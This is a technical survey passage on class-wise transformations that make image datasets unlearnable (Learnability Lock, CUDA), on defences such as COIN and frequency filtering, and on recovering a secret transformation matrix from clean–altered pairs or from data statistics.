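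The method requires one transformation per class instead of one for all images. It also assumes whoever collects the images (the scraper) sorts them into roughly the same classes as the owner did. If the scraper's labels split the owner's classes and mix them together, the transformation no longer predicts the label.

### How Learnability Lock learns its scales and shifts

Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, give each class y its own scale w and shift b for every pixel value:

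altered input = w ⊙ x + b

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is a class-wise affine perturbation with a diagonal T. For CIFAR-10 it takes 2 × 3,072 × 10 = 61,440 numbers, which also serve as a key, since an authorised user can subtract b and divide by w. Peng and Chen also built a nonlinear version from small residual networks.

They choose w and b by solving

min over θ of the average of [ min over w, b of L(f(w ⊙ x + b), y) ]

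where θ stands for the weights of a network f. Adversarial training has a maximum on the inside, because its attack makes each image harder. Here both levels lower the loss. The transformation makes the images fit the current network, and the network then finds little left to learn from the pictures themselves.

Training starts with every w at 1 and every b at 0, which changes nothing, and repeats four steps:

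1. Apply the current w and b to the clean images.
2. Train the network on some batches of the altered images (20 batches for CIFAR-10).
3. Go through the whole training set and move w and b down the gradient of the loss.
4. Clip each w to between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2, and each b to between −ε/2 and ε/2.

It stops once the network's error on the altered images falls to about 10%. For every full pass through the data used to train w and b, the network trains on only twenty batches of 256 images, about a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. This difference helps explain why the network learns the shortcut.

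The clipping keeps every change within the budget ε. A pixel value x changes by (w − 1)x + b, and since x is at most 1, the scale and the shift each contribute at most ε/2. With ε = 8/255, the scales lie between 0.984 and 1.016, and a pixel can change by at most 4 levels if it is black, 6 if it is mid-grey and 8 if it is white.

### What the lock does to accuracy

Peng and Chen made the lock with a ResNet-18 and then trained several networks from scratch on clean, locked and unlocked images. All were tested on clean images:

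| Dataset | Network | Clean | Locked | Unlocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.60% | 12.38% | 90.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.28% | 15.62% | 95.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 90.76% | 15.07% | 91.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 94.36% | 14.75% | 93.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 68.46% | 8.58% | 67.16% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | 81.57% | 9.97% | 81.90% |

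Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on the ten-class datasets and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the networks trained on locked CIFAR-100 did learn something. Some unlocked results are higher than the clean ones and others are lower, which suggests the differences are mostly chance variation between training runs.

An owner can also lock only some classes. When Peng and Chen locked four of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the trained network misclassified almost every image from those four and classified the rest about as accurately as usual.

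They also tried a single transformation for the whole dataset, which can't reveal the label. Accuracy still fell by 20 to 30 percent, probably because clean test images differ from the training images by one fixed transformation, which acts like a universal attack on the trained model.

Ordinary data augmentation, which varies the images during training, does little against the lock. Random noise, blurring, cropping and flipping left accuracy at 20% or less. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, did best, raising accuracy from 14.79% to 43.88%.

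Adversarial training is a harder test of the lock. Peng and Chen trained a ResNet-50 against ten-step attacks with a budget of 8/255. When trained on images altered with error-minimising noise, the additive method that the lock builds on, the network reached 85.89% accuracy, close to the 87% they give as the best result of adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10. When trained on locked images, it reached only 65.53%. Training against scales and shifts worked less well than training against ordinary added noise, so knowing the form of the lock did not help the scraper.

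Peng and Chen suspect that scaling and shifting produce more complicated patterns than adding noise does. The algebra makes this doubtful for the linear lock. If m is the average value of a pixel over its class, the change to that pixel is

(w − 1)x + b = [(w − 1)m + b] + (w − 1)(x − m)

The part in square brackets is the same for every image in the class, so it is an ordinary added pattern. Only the last term depends on the image. The scale differs from 1 by at most 4/255, and CIFAR pixel values typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the range, so the last term is usually no more than about 1 level. The linear lock is therefore very nearly a class-wise added pattern.

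The size of the changes doesn't explain the result either, because an attack with a budget of 8/255 could cancel any change the lock makes. The advantage may come from how Peng and Chen trained the lock. They could have tested this by fixing every w at 1, learning only b with the same procedure, and repeating the adversarial training, but they don't report doing so.

A class-wise added pattern can also be a key. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) computes noise for each image, averages it over each class, and gives authorised users the resulting pattern for each class. For CIFAR-10, this key would contain half as many numbers as the linear lock needs.

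### Random blurs

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs each class of images with its own small filter, drawn at random rather than learned. For CIFAR-10, each filter is 3 × 3, with a 1 in a random position and random numbers between 0 and 0.3 in the other eight. If the 1 is not in the centre, the filter also shifts the picture by a pixel. The ten filters have 90 weights in total. Altering the whole of CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, compared with 22.6 hours for REM, an additive method designed to withstand adversarial training.

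The weights of a filter add up to about 2.2 on average, so blurring also brightens the image. To bring the values back into range, CUDA divides each blurred image by its own largest pixel value:

altered input = Tx / max(Tx)

where T is the blur matrix for the class. This division makes CUDA linear only up to a factor for each image. With the two-pixel matrix that adds a quarter of each neighbour, (0.8, 0.4) becomes (0.9, 0.6) and then, after division by 0.9, (1, 0.667). An image half as bright, (0.4, 0.2), becomes (0.45, 0.3) and then also (1, 0.667). A truly linear perturbation would have kept the second image half as bright as the first.

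A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images classified 94.66% of the clean test images correctly. After training on CUDA images it managed 18.48%. Sadasivan and colleagues then ran three checks on the cause:

- With the same filter for every class, accuracy was 90.47%, so the loss of detail accounts for only about four points.
- On test images blurred with the filter of their own class, the CUDA-trained network scored 99.91%.
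- On test images blurred with the filter of another class, it scored 2.53%, far below guessing.

The network had clearly learned to recognise the filters. Kim and Sandoval-Segura repeated the last two checks in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) and got 93.17% and 6.38%.

### Why a blur gives away the class

Sadasivan and colleagues analyse a simplified case with two classes, whose average images are μ and −μ. Pixels vary independently around these averages with variance 1. The best classifier for clean data is then linear and uses only the sign of μ·x. Blurring class y multiplies its images by a matrix A with ones on the diagonal and a number a on either side of it. This moves the average to Aμ or −Aμ and changes the covariance from the identity to A².

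With two pixels and a = 0.25, blurring raises the correlation between them from 0 to 0.5/1.0625, or about 0.47. If the owner blurs one class this way and leaves the other alone, a classifier can use this correlation to help tell the classes apart. The best boundary is then curved, because it depends on products of pixel values. In clean images, neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated in both classes, so the classifier tends to assign clean images to the class that the owner left alone. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any blur of one class, there is a blur of the other that lowers accuracy on clean data, though the theorem doesn't quantify the drop.

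A class-wise added pattern moves the averages but not the covariances, so in this model the best boundary stays straight. This fits the argument of Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, that unlearnable data works by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. As evidence, they show that networks trained partly on such data are more vulnerable to one-step attacks, which rely on linear behaviour. They also made additive noise using only a linear classifier. This took about 41 seconds of computing for CIFAR-10, and the noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77%. The eight methods in their main comparison all add noise. CUDA may work differently, since its shortcut is a curved boundary, at least in the simplified case.

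### Why defences against added noise struggle

Adversarial training works against most additive methods because the attack used in training can cancel the owner's pattern, so the network can no longer rely on it to predict the label and has to learn from the picture. Sadasivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against attacks with a budget of 4/255. It reached 89.51% accuracy when trained on clean images and 88.62% on images with error-minimising noise, but only 44.40% on CUDA images. With larger budgets, accuracy on CUDA images fell to 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. The best result on CUDA images from any adversarial training they tried was 51.19%.

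CUDA's blur is too large for such an attack to cancel. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that CUDA's changes to CIFAR-10 images had an average Euclidean length of 6.63, compared with 0.99 to 1.72 for six other methods. The largest change to a single pixel value averaged 0.54, or about 138 levels on the 0–255 scale. Most of the change lies along edges, where neighbouring pixels differ.

Greyscale conversion also fails against CUDA, because CUDA applies the same filter to all three colour channels. Converting a blurred image to greyscale therefore gives the same result, up to a scale factor, as blurring a greyscale image. The filter's effect remains, and accuracy was only 20.12%. Greyscale conversion worked better on REM images, raising accuracy to 70.76%, because many additive patterns depend on colour.

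Much of CUDA's strength comes from this larger budget. Liu and colleagues clipped its changes to 8/255, the usual limit for additive methods. With ordinary augmentation, a network trained on the clipped images reached 87.45% accuracy, compared with 24.74% on unclipped CUDA images and 91.45% on clean ones. This is a rough test, though, because clipping cuts off the large changes along edges, so the result is no longer a blur. A milder filter that stayed within the limit without clipping might work better or worse. Still, Learnability Lock protects CIFAR-10 effectively within the 8/255 limit, so learning the transformation probably matters a great deal at small budgets.

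Additive methods can also resist adversarial training to some extent, although CUDA resists it over a wider range of training budgets. REM held a ResNet-18 to 48.16% test accuracy at a training budget of 4/255, nearly as low as CUDA did, but doubling the budget raised accuracy to 78.71%. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.5% after adversarial training on its own additive data, whose perturbations stay within 8/255.

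Sadasivan and colleagues also tried to break CUDA with blurs. Training with random blurring gave at most 13.37% accuracy. They also tried adversarial training in which the attack learned a filter for each class instead of added noise, hoping to undo the blur. This reached at most 46.21%. They conclude that a scraper can't reverse the blur without the filters or some clean images. That conclusion is about recovering the filters from the data, which a scraper who only wants to train a model doesn't need to do.

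### Hiding the blur behind a random matrix

*Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI 2025) introduces a defence called COIN. The paper represents a blurred image as Ax, where the matrix A is the same for all images in a class. The model learns to recognise A, so COIN multiplies each image by a different random matrix R, and the model then trains on RAx.

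They use two measures of how much the matrices reveal about the class. Inconsistency within classes is the variance of each matrix entry over all images in a class, averaged over entries and classes. It is zero for CUDA, where every image in a class has the same matrix. Consistency between classes is the cosine of the angle between the average matrices of two classes, each written as a single list of numbers. For the identity and the two-pixel matrix with 0.25 off the diagonal, the lists are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0.25, 0.25, 1), and the cosine is 0.97.

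Higher values of either measure should make the class harder to infer from the matrix. Li and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two classes by varying one measure while holding the other constant. Accuracy on clean data increased with each measure.

Each row of R replaces one pixel with a weighted average of two nearby pixels. For every pixel, COIN draws a random shift between −α and α. A shift of 1.3 falls between the pixels one and two places along, so the new value is 0.7 times the first plus 0.3 times the second. Shifts past the edge wrap around to the other side.

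For pictures, COIN draws random horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 2 pixels in either direction for each pixel, then blends the four nearest pixels by bilinear interpolation. This is the same calculation as rotating a picture, except that each pixel moves independently. COIN therefore adds so much random variation that the differences between the class filters become hard to detect, though it doesn't remove the blur.

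Li and colleagues compared COIN with eleven other defences. The table gives average accuracy over four networks trained on CUDA images, with the two best earlier defences:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.92% | 13.42% | 22.60% |
| JPEG compression | 41.65% | 30.18% | 30.18% |
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 33.85% | 36.60% |
| COIN | 72.41% | 47.41% | 37.48% |

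They report that COIN beats the earlier defences by 19.17 to 44.63 points on the two CIFAR datasets. Averaging their table's results over both datasets gives a similar range, 19.5 to 43.8 points. COIN's lead over adversarial training is 25.4 points on CIFAR-10 but only 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

COIN's lead over adversarial training shrinks to 0.9 points on the larger ImageNet images. CUDA uses 9 × 9 filters there, and shifts of up to 2 pixels may be too small to hide differences between filters of that size. Even on CIFAR-10, COIN stays more than 20 points below the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. COIN's own distortion may cause some of that gap, since moving every pixel independently destroys fine detail.

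Li and colleagues also designed two new unlearnable datasets, one with purely horizontal blurs and one with purely vertical blurs. COIN raised accuracy on both from about 41% to between 72% and 73%. Even without a defence, these blurs protect the data less well than CUDA does, so they add little to the evidence.

A scraper also has to know when to use COIN. Blurred images tend to have dark edges, probably because the filter treats pixels beyond the edge as black. Li and colleagues add up the pixel values along each edge in each colour channel and pass the 12 sums to a linear classifier. The classifier separated blurred images from other kinds of unlearnable data 89% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% of the time on a 20-class ImageNet set. The test sets contained no clean images, so these figures don't show how often it would mistake a clean one for a blurred one.

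### A fixed matrix does most of the work

Kim and Sandoval-Segura got better results than COIN with two simpler linear operations. They first sharpen each image with a filter that weights the centre pixel by about 2.5 and each of its four nearest neighbours by about −0.375, drawing the exact weights at random for each image. Then they remove fine detail by keeping only the lowest 30% of frequencies for CIFAR-10, 40% for CIFAR-100 and 5% for the larger ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images treated this way reached 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 53.33% on CIFAR-100 and 43.08% on 100 ImageNet classes. With COIN, the same network reached 71.90%, 48.63% and 37.80%, though the training settings differ.

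Neither step is enough alone on CIFAR-10. Random sharpening gave 29.01% and frequency filtering gave 37.48%. A fixed sharpening filter followed by frequency filtering gave 72.60%, so randomizing the sharpening added only about six points.

This result complicates Li and colleagues' explanation. Fixed sharpening and filtering together multiply every image by the same matrix M, which turns each class's blur matrix A into MA. All images in a class still share one matrix, so inconsistency within classes stays at zero. If the two measures explain the gain from 23.25% to 72.60%, all of it must come from making the classes' matrices more alike. Frequency filtering could well do that, because small blurs have similar effects on low frequencies and differ mainly in their effects on high ones.

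Low-pass filtering, which removes high frequencies, works even better against added patterns. A linear filter F turns x + b into Fx + Fb. If the pattern b consists mostly of fine detail, Fb almost vanishes while most of the picture survives. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this one step restores much of what a network can learn from several existing kinds of additive unlearnable data. The paper's own method trains a noise generator while removing a random band of frequencies at each step, so that the noise has to work with whatever frequencies remain. Low-pass filtering is weaker against a blur A because filtering and blurring give nearly the same result in either order. FAx is close to AFx, so the frequencies that the filter keeps still carry the class's blur.

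### When the scraper also has clean images

Class-wise transformations protect only the images they alter. Sadasivan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with 80% CUDA images. It reached 85.61% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on only the clean 20%. Peng and Chen estimate that an owner has to lock at least 60% of the training set to have a real effect.

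Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for additive methods. They attribute it to the average gradients from altered and clean images, which are nearly perpendicular after about ten passes through the data. A training step that fits the altered images therefore neither helps nor harms what the network learns from the clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues' additive method does more damage to mixed data. It moves images of different classes closer together, which raises the lowest error any classifier could achieve. With half of CIFAR-10 altered this way, accuracy was 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for the clean half alone. The tradeoff is weaker protection when all the images are altered, with accuracy at 28.12%. The lock and CUDA instead make the classes in the altered data easier to tell apart, so there is little reason to expect them to spoil what a network learns from clean images.

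## Recovering the matrix from pairs of clean and altered inputs

A scraper who has clean versions of some altered images may be able to work out the transformation and undo it on the rest. If the attack adds the same pattern b to every image, one pair is enough, because subtracting the clean image from the altered one gives b. Zamichos and colleagues point out that a learned matrix T is harder to recover. One pair provides D equations, one for each output pixel, but T has D² unknown entries. On MNIST, that means 784 equations for 614,656 unknowns.

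### Two matrices that fit the same pair

The shear with rows (1, 0) and (−0.12, 1) and the diagonal matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −0.2) both send (10, 1) to (10, −0.2). An observer who has only this pair can't tell which matrix the attacker used. The two give different results on other inputs. For example, the shear leaves (0, 1) unchanged, while the diagonal matrix sends it to (0, −0.2).

These are two of infinitely many candidates. For any numbers p and r, the matrix with rows (p, 10 − 10p) and (r, −0.2 − 10r) fits the pair. A second pair would determine all four entries if its clean input weren't a multiple of (10, 1). The clean input (−10, −1) wouldn't help, because any matrix sends it to −1 times the first output.

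### The counting rule

Suppose the observer knows the clean inputs x₁ to xₙ and their altered versions. If a new input is a weighted sum of the clean inputs, such as 2x₁ − 3x₂, its altered version is the same weighted sum of their altered versions, 2Tx₁ − 3Tx₂. The pairs therefore determine what T does to every weighted sum of the clean inputs, a set called their span.

The pairs don't determine how T acts on inputs outside the span of the known clean inputs. If the span is not the whole space, some non-zero vector v is perpendicular to every known input. For any vector u, the matrix T + uvᵀ fits all the pairs as well as T does, because uvᵀxᵢ = u(v·xᵢ) = 0. But it sends v to Tv + ‖v‖²u, which can be any vector, depending on u. So the observer needs D linearly independent clean inputs to identify T, and D are enough.

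*Transpose-free linear algebra* (Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend, 2026) describes all the matrices that fit a given set of pairs. With n independent inputs, D(D − n) numbers remain free. After 100 pairs on MNIST, 536,256 of the original 614,656 are still free. More computing power can't reduce this number because the pairs don't contain the missing information.

Privacy researchers call this kind of recovery a known-plaintext attack. *Linear Model Against Malicious Adversaries with Local Differential Privacy* (2022) hides records by multiplying them by secret matrices, and argues that in practice an adversary knows too few records to recover the matrix. Recovering an affine perturbation Tx + b takes one more pair than recovering a linear one, D + 1 in all. Subtracting one pair from each of the others removes b. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known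 Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) uses this step against rotated and shifted data.

### The rank of T does not matter

The number of pairs needed to recover T depends on the number of pixels and on what the observer knows about the form of T. For example, a diagonal matrix can have full rank, but an observer who knows that it is diagonal may need only one pair. Zamichos and colleagues instead tie the number of pairs to the rank of T, and they say one pair is too few because the rank should be larger than 1.

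Low rank doesn't reduce the number of pairs needed either. If T − I = uvᵀ, which has rank 1, the change to an image x is (v·x)u. The first pair reveals the direction of u, but each later pair adds only one number, v·x. Since v has D entries, the observer still needs D pairs. *Operator learning without the adjoint* (Boullé, Halikias and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a matrix of the form uvᵀ.

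Halikias and Townsend (2022), in *Structured matrix recovery from matrix-vector products*, proved that 2k products are enough to recover a matrix of rank k if the solver can multiply by both the matrix and its transpose. Clean-altered pairs provide only products with T. Halikias and colleagues showed that, without the transpose, any method guaranteed to find even a nearly best low-rank approximation to every D by D matrix needs D products. A particular T may be easier.

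### The MNIST experiment and its estimator

Zamichos and colleagues tested recovery on MNIST with 1, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 784 pairs. For each number, they estimated T by least squares and used the inverse of the estimate to restore the altered test images. The estimate improved with more pairs, and they concluded that recovering roughly the original accuracy takes almost 784 pairs. They tested nothing between 512 and 784, so if 512 pairs were too few, the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

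The result is in line with the counting rule, but the choice of estimator may have made recovery look harder than it is. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the clean images and Y the matrix whose rows are the altered ones. The printed formula is

estimate of Tᵀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

XᵀX has 784 rows and columns, and its rank can't exceed the number of images, so it has no inverse for any of the first six numbers of pairs. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) notes that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 MNIST images, so XᵀX has no inverse for 784 pairs either. Standardising the images with one overall average doesn't fix this, because the 65 pixels then all have the same constant value and their columns in X are identical.

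Zamichos and colleagues most likely used the general pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix. Of all the matrices that fit the pairs, it gives the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum. That matrix sends every direction perpendicular to the clean images in the pairs to zero. With one pair, the estimated matrix turns every image into a multiple of the one known altered image. Its pseudoinverse turns every altered image into a multiple of the one known clean image, so the classifier would receive 10,000 copies of the same digit at different brightness levels.

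Dynamic mode decomposition commonly uses the same estimator to fit a matrix to successive snapshots of a physical system, such as a moving fluid. Baddoo, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) say in *Physics-informed dynamic mode decomposition (piDMD)* that the resulting models are sensitive to noise and rarely work outside the data used to fit them.

### Estimating the change instead

An attacker who wants the images to stay recognisable will usually choose a T fairly close to the identity. An observer can use this by estimating T − I instead of T, applying the same method with the changes Y − X in place of Y, and then adding the identity to the result. The estimated matrix then leaves directions that the pairs don't cover unchanged instead of mapping them to zero.

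Zamichos and colleagues report no such test, so the comparison below is a calculation. It assumes that the attacker used the shear and that the observer has only the pair (10, 1) and (10, −0.2). The last column shows the result from each estimate for (9, 0.92), the altered version of (9, 2).

| What the observer estimates | Estimated T, by rows | Its result for (0, 1) | Restored version of (9, 0.92) |
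| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | (0.990, 0.099), (−0.020, −0.002) | (0.099, −0.002) | (8.98, 0.90) |
| T − I | (1, 0), (−0.119, 0.988) | (0, 0.988) | (9, 2.01) |
| Correct values | (1, 0), (−0.12, 1) | (0, 1) | (9, 2) |

Estimating T − I gets close to the right answer from a single pair. But if the attacker had used the diagonal matrix, the correct result for (0, 1) would be (0, −0.2), and estimating T directly would come closer. On a direction v that the pairs don't cover, estimating T directly gives an error of Tv, while estimating T − I gives an error of (T − I)v. Estimating T − I is therefore better when (T − I)v is shorter than Tv.

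Statisticians do something similar when they pull a regression towards a plausible starting value instead of towards zero. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) interprets this as a correction to the starting value. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) adds that this reduces bias only if the starting value is closer to the truth than the unadjusted estimate is.

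On MNIST, the identity looks like a better starting value than the zero matrix, because the full matrix changed the images far less than setting every pixel to zero would have.

The way the attacker learns T also makes it easier to recover. Training builds T − I out of the training images, so T − I acts mainly on patterns that many images share, and a moderate number of pairs would probably cover those patterns. If the observer's clean images are the ones the attacker trained on, they cover everything that T changes, and the estimate is exact. In that case, 100 pairs would be enough to recover the full CIFAR-100 matrix.

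### How structure lowers the count

An observer who knows the form of T has fewer unknowns to find. The table gives the number of pairs needed for inputs with D values, assuming exact data and suitable images.

| Form of T | Unknown numbers | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any matrix | D² | D |
| Symmetric | D(D + 1)/2 | D |
| Orthogonal | D(D − 1)/2 | D − 1, up to a reflection |
| A separate 3 × 3 kernel for each pixel | about 9D | 9 |
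| A scale and a shift for each pixel | 2D | 2 |
| Diagonal | D | 1 |
| One 3 × 3 convolution | 9 | usually 1 |
| The same 3 × 3 matrix for every point of an object | 9 | 1 object with 3 independent points |

If T is diagonal, the observer can recover each diagonal entry by dividing the altered pixel by the clean one. This works wherever the clean pixel isn't zero, so one image without black pixels reveals the whole matrix. If the image has black pixels, the observer needs other images to recover the entries at those positions. The diagonal variant of MUAT is therefore almost as easy to recover as an added pattern, although Zamichos and colleagues describe their attack in general as hard for outsiders to obtain.

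Two pairs of clean and altered images from the same class are enough to find Learnability Lock's scales w and shifts b for that class, provided the two clean images differ at every pixel. If a pixel has clean values of 0.2 and 0.7 and altered values of 0.212 and 0.707, then w = (0.707 − 0.212)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.99 and b = 0.212 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.014. Finding the scales and shifts for all classes in a ten-class dataset takes at least 20 pairs.

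One image altered by a 3 × 3 convolution gives D equations for only nine weights, but these may not determine the weights if the image is too simple. Away from its edges, for example, a uniform image gives only the sum of the weights. Because CUDA rescales each blurred image, the observer can recover the filter only up to a constant factor and the clean images only up to brightness. If the kernel varies from pixel to pixel, each output pixel has its own nine weights but gets only one equation per pair, so the observer needs nine pairs.

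For the point-cloud attack, each pair of clean and altered points gives three equations, so three pairs determine the matrix's nine entries if the clean points don't lie in a common plane with the origin. The observer also has to know which altered point came from which clean one. The order of the points can't be relied on for this, because it carries no meaning in a point cloud.

Halikias and Townsend proved that D − 1 pairs never determine an orthogonal matrix uniquely, even though it has only about half as many free numbers as a general matrix, which suggests that about D/2 pairs should be enough. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so part of each new output already follows from the earlier ones, and later pairs add less and less information. Giannella and colleagues found that if the D − 1 inputs are independent, exactly two candidates remain. One is the other combined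 with a reflection, so an observer who knows that T is a rotation can tell which is right.

Each colour photograph also provides three pairs if Zamichos and colleagues applied the same matrix to each colour channel, as their definition of D suggests. For CIFAR-100, D would then be 1,024, and 342 photographs could be enough. But the three channels of a photograph tend to look alike, so the third pair may add little.

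Most of these counts come from Halikias and Townsend or follow from their method, which lets the solver choose the inputs. An observer can choose inputs only with access to the program that alters the images. With that access, a white image would reveal a diagonal T, and an image with a single bright pixel would reveal one column of any T. Without it, the observer has to use whatever images are available. Halikias and Townsend cite a result that almost any inputs work as well as specially chosen ones for matrix types whose entries depend linearly on their unknowns. However, photographs are not arbitrary inputs, and MNIST digits are among the exceptions because their backgrounds are black.

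### Clipping, rounding and noise

All these counts hold only if the altered image is exactly Tx, which it isn't when pixel values are clipped. If a pixel at 0.9 has a factor of 1.2, the result is 1.08, which the attacker stores as 1. Dividing 1 by 0.9 then gives a factor of 1.11 instead of 1.2. The observer can avoid this error by ignoring altered pixels at the ends of the range. Each row of T has its own set of equations, so a clipped pixel makes only one equation in one row unusable. Rows for pixels that are often clipped will need more pairs.

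Rounding matters most when the known inputs are similar. Suppose the matrix has rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), and the clean inputs are (0.8, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.41). Only the difference of 0.01 in the second pixel separates the effects of the two columns. Rounding to 256 levels can change the difference between two altered values by up to 0.0039, and dividing by 0.01 makes that an error of up to 0.39. The estimate of the 0.25 entry could therefore be anywhere between −0.14 and 0.64.

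Rounding can also obscure the lock's scales, because they all lie within 0.016 of 1. With clean values of 0.2 and 0.7, rounding can shift the estimated scale by up to 0.008, half the largest deviation from 1 allowed. If the clean values differ by only 0.1, the error can reach 0.039, more than twice that deviation. An observer would need several pairs from each class, or at least pairs with strong contrast.

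More pairs than the minimum help, since random errors partly cancel in a least-squares fit. With exactly D pairs, a fit to a full matrix reproduces the errors along with the signal. An observer can also limit the damage by adding a small constant c to the diagonal of XᵀX:

estimate of Tᵀ = I + (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Y − X)

This inverse always exists, and the estimate stays near the identity in directions about which the pairs contain little information. Knowing the form of T also helps against noise. Baddoo and colleagues fitted a matrix to a simulated travelling wave with 2% noise. The unrestricted fit's predictions diverged immediately, but they were accurate when the matrix was required to be circulant, which is the form of a convolution that wraps around at the edges.

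### Recovering enough to restore accuracy

Even with all 70,000 MNIST pairs, an observer could not identify every entry of T. The same 65 pixels are black in every image, so the columns of T for those pixels always multiply zeros and could hold any values without changing the output. An observer needs pairs for at most 719 linearly independent images to determine what T does to every image in the dataset.

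Accuracy may recover well before that. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) found that 40 patterns account for about 82% of the variation among 12,000 digits. If the observer estimates T − I from pairs that cover those patterns and the average digit, the attack keeps its effect only on the remaining 18%. If T changes all patterns in the same proportion, the change left on a typical digit is about 42% of its original length, since √0.18 ≈ 0.42. Less is left if T acts mostly on common patterns, as expected from its training.

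A change of 42% could still fool the classifier on many digits, because the effect of an adversarial change depends more on its direction than on its size. Covering the 40 patterns well also takes more than 40 ordinary digits. But accuracy should rise gradually as pairs accumulate, and it could approach its original level with far fewer than 784 pairs. Repeating the MNIST experiment with both estimators, and with more pair counts between 128 and 784, would show how many pairs an observer needs.

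## Recovering the transformation with few pairs or none

An observer without clean-altered pairs may still have a set of altered images and a separate set of clean images of the same kind, such as MNIST digits that the attacker never altered. The observer can compare the statistics of the two sets, though not the images one by one.

### An unknown rotation

Let m be the average clean image and Σ the covariance matrix of the clean images, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Multiplying every image by T changes the average to Tm and the covariance to TΣTᵀ. The observer can estimate Tm and TΣTᵀ from the altered images and look for a matrix that would produce them from m and Σ.

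Many matrices do. Take two uncorrelated pixels with mean 0 and variance 1, so that Σ = I, and let T have rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). The altered covariance TTᵀ has rows (1.0625, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.0625). Now let Q be the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The product TQ has rows (0.95, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.65), which looks nothing like T, yet it gives the same covariance because QQᵀ = I. Any other rotation or reflection would work too. When Σ isn't the identity, the matrices that fit are

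TSQS⁻¹

where S is the symmetric square root of Σ, so S² = Σ. On MNIST-sized images, Q has 306,936 free numbers, about half as many as T itself. A non-zero average removes only 783 of them. Collecting more images makes the estimates more accurate but leaves Q just as free.

Knowing the form of T can rule out every other candidate. If T is known to be symmetric with only positive eigenvalues, as with a mild symmetric blur, only one matrix fits. In the example, that matrix is T.

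### When the observer can find the rotation

The covariance is more useful if the observer knows that T is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the data without stretching them, so the direction in which the clean data vary most maps to the direction in which the altered data vary most, and likewise for the remaining directions in order of variance. If the variances are all different, only the sign of each direction remains unknown, which leaves 2^D candidates for T. When two variances are equal, the observer can't tell from the covariance how far T rotated the data in the plane of those two directions.

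Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, based an attack on this idea. It targets an organisation that multiplies private records by a secret orthogonal matrix before publishing them. The multiplication preserves the distances between records, so outsiders can still group similar ones. The attacker has a separate sample from the same population, tries every combination of signs on it, and keeps the combination whose result best matches the published records in a statistical test.

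With a sample 5% as large as the original data, the attack recovered 1,000 two-dimensional points almost exactly. On census records with three attributes (age, education and weekly working hours), the average error was between 5% and 14% of a record's length, depending on the size of the sample. But each extra dimension doubles the number of combinations to search. The search took 143 seconds in two dimensions and about 35 hours in twelve, so it is too slow for images.

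Liu and colleagues could have determined the signs with D comparisons of averages instead of 2^D tests. If the clean average isn't zero along some direction, comparing it with the altered average along the matching direction determines the sign. Their two-dimensional data had an average of (−10, 10), far enough from zero to determine both signs.

They suggest that owners could defend themselves with a matrix R of random numbers, which they say hides the covariance. They average over all possible choices of R, but an owner publishes data made with only one, and the covariance of those data is RΣRᵀ. R also needs many more rows than columns to preserve distances accurately. Its columns are then nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length, so the original attack should still roughly work.

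For a general T, the shape of the data can reveal the rotation. If two pixels vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating the square tilts it without changing the covariance. A Gaussian cloud with equal variances is round, so rotating it changes nothing.

Independent component analysis (ICA) extends this to many dimensions. It treats each input as a mixture As of independent sources s, at most one of them Gaussian, and recovers A except for the order, sign and scale of the sources. Running ICA on clean data gives A and on altered data gives TA, so an observer who can match the sources by the shapes of their distributions can multiply TA by the inverse of A to get T. The observer can't tell apart sources whose distributions have identical shapes, or determine the sign of a source whose distribution is symmetric. Giannella and colleagues describe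 an earlier attack of this kind on private records and expect it to be quite inaccurate when the attacker knows very few of the records. Photographs probably fit the assumption of independent sources only roughly.

### A scale and a shift for each pixel

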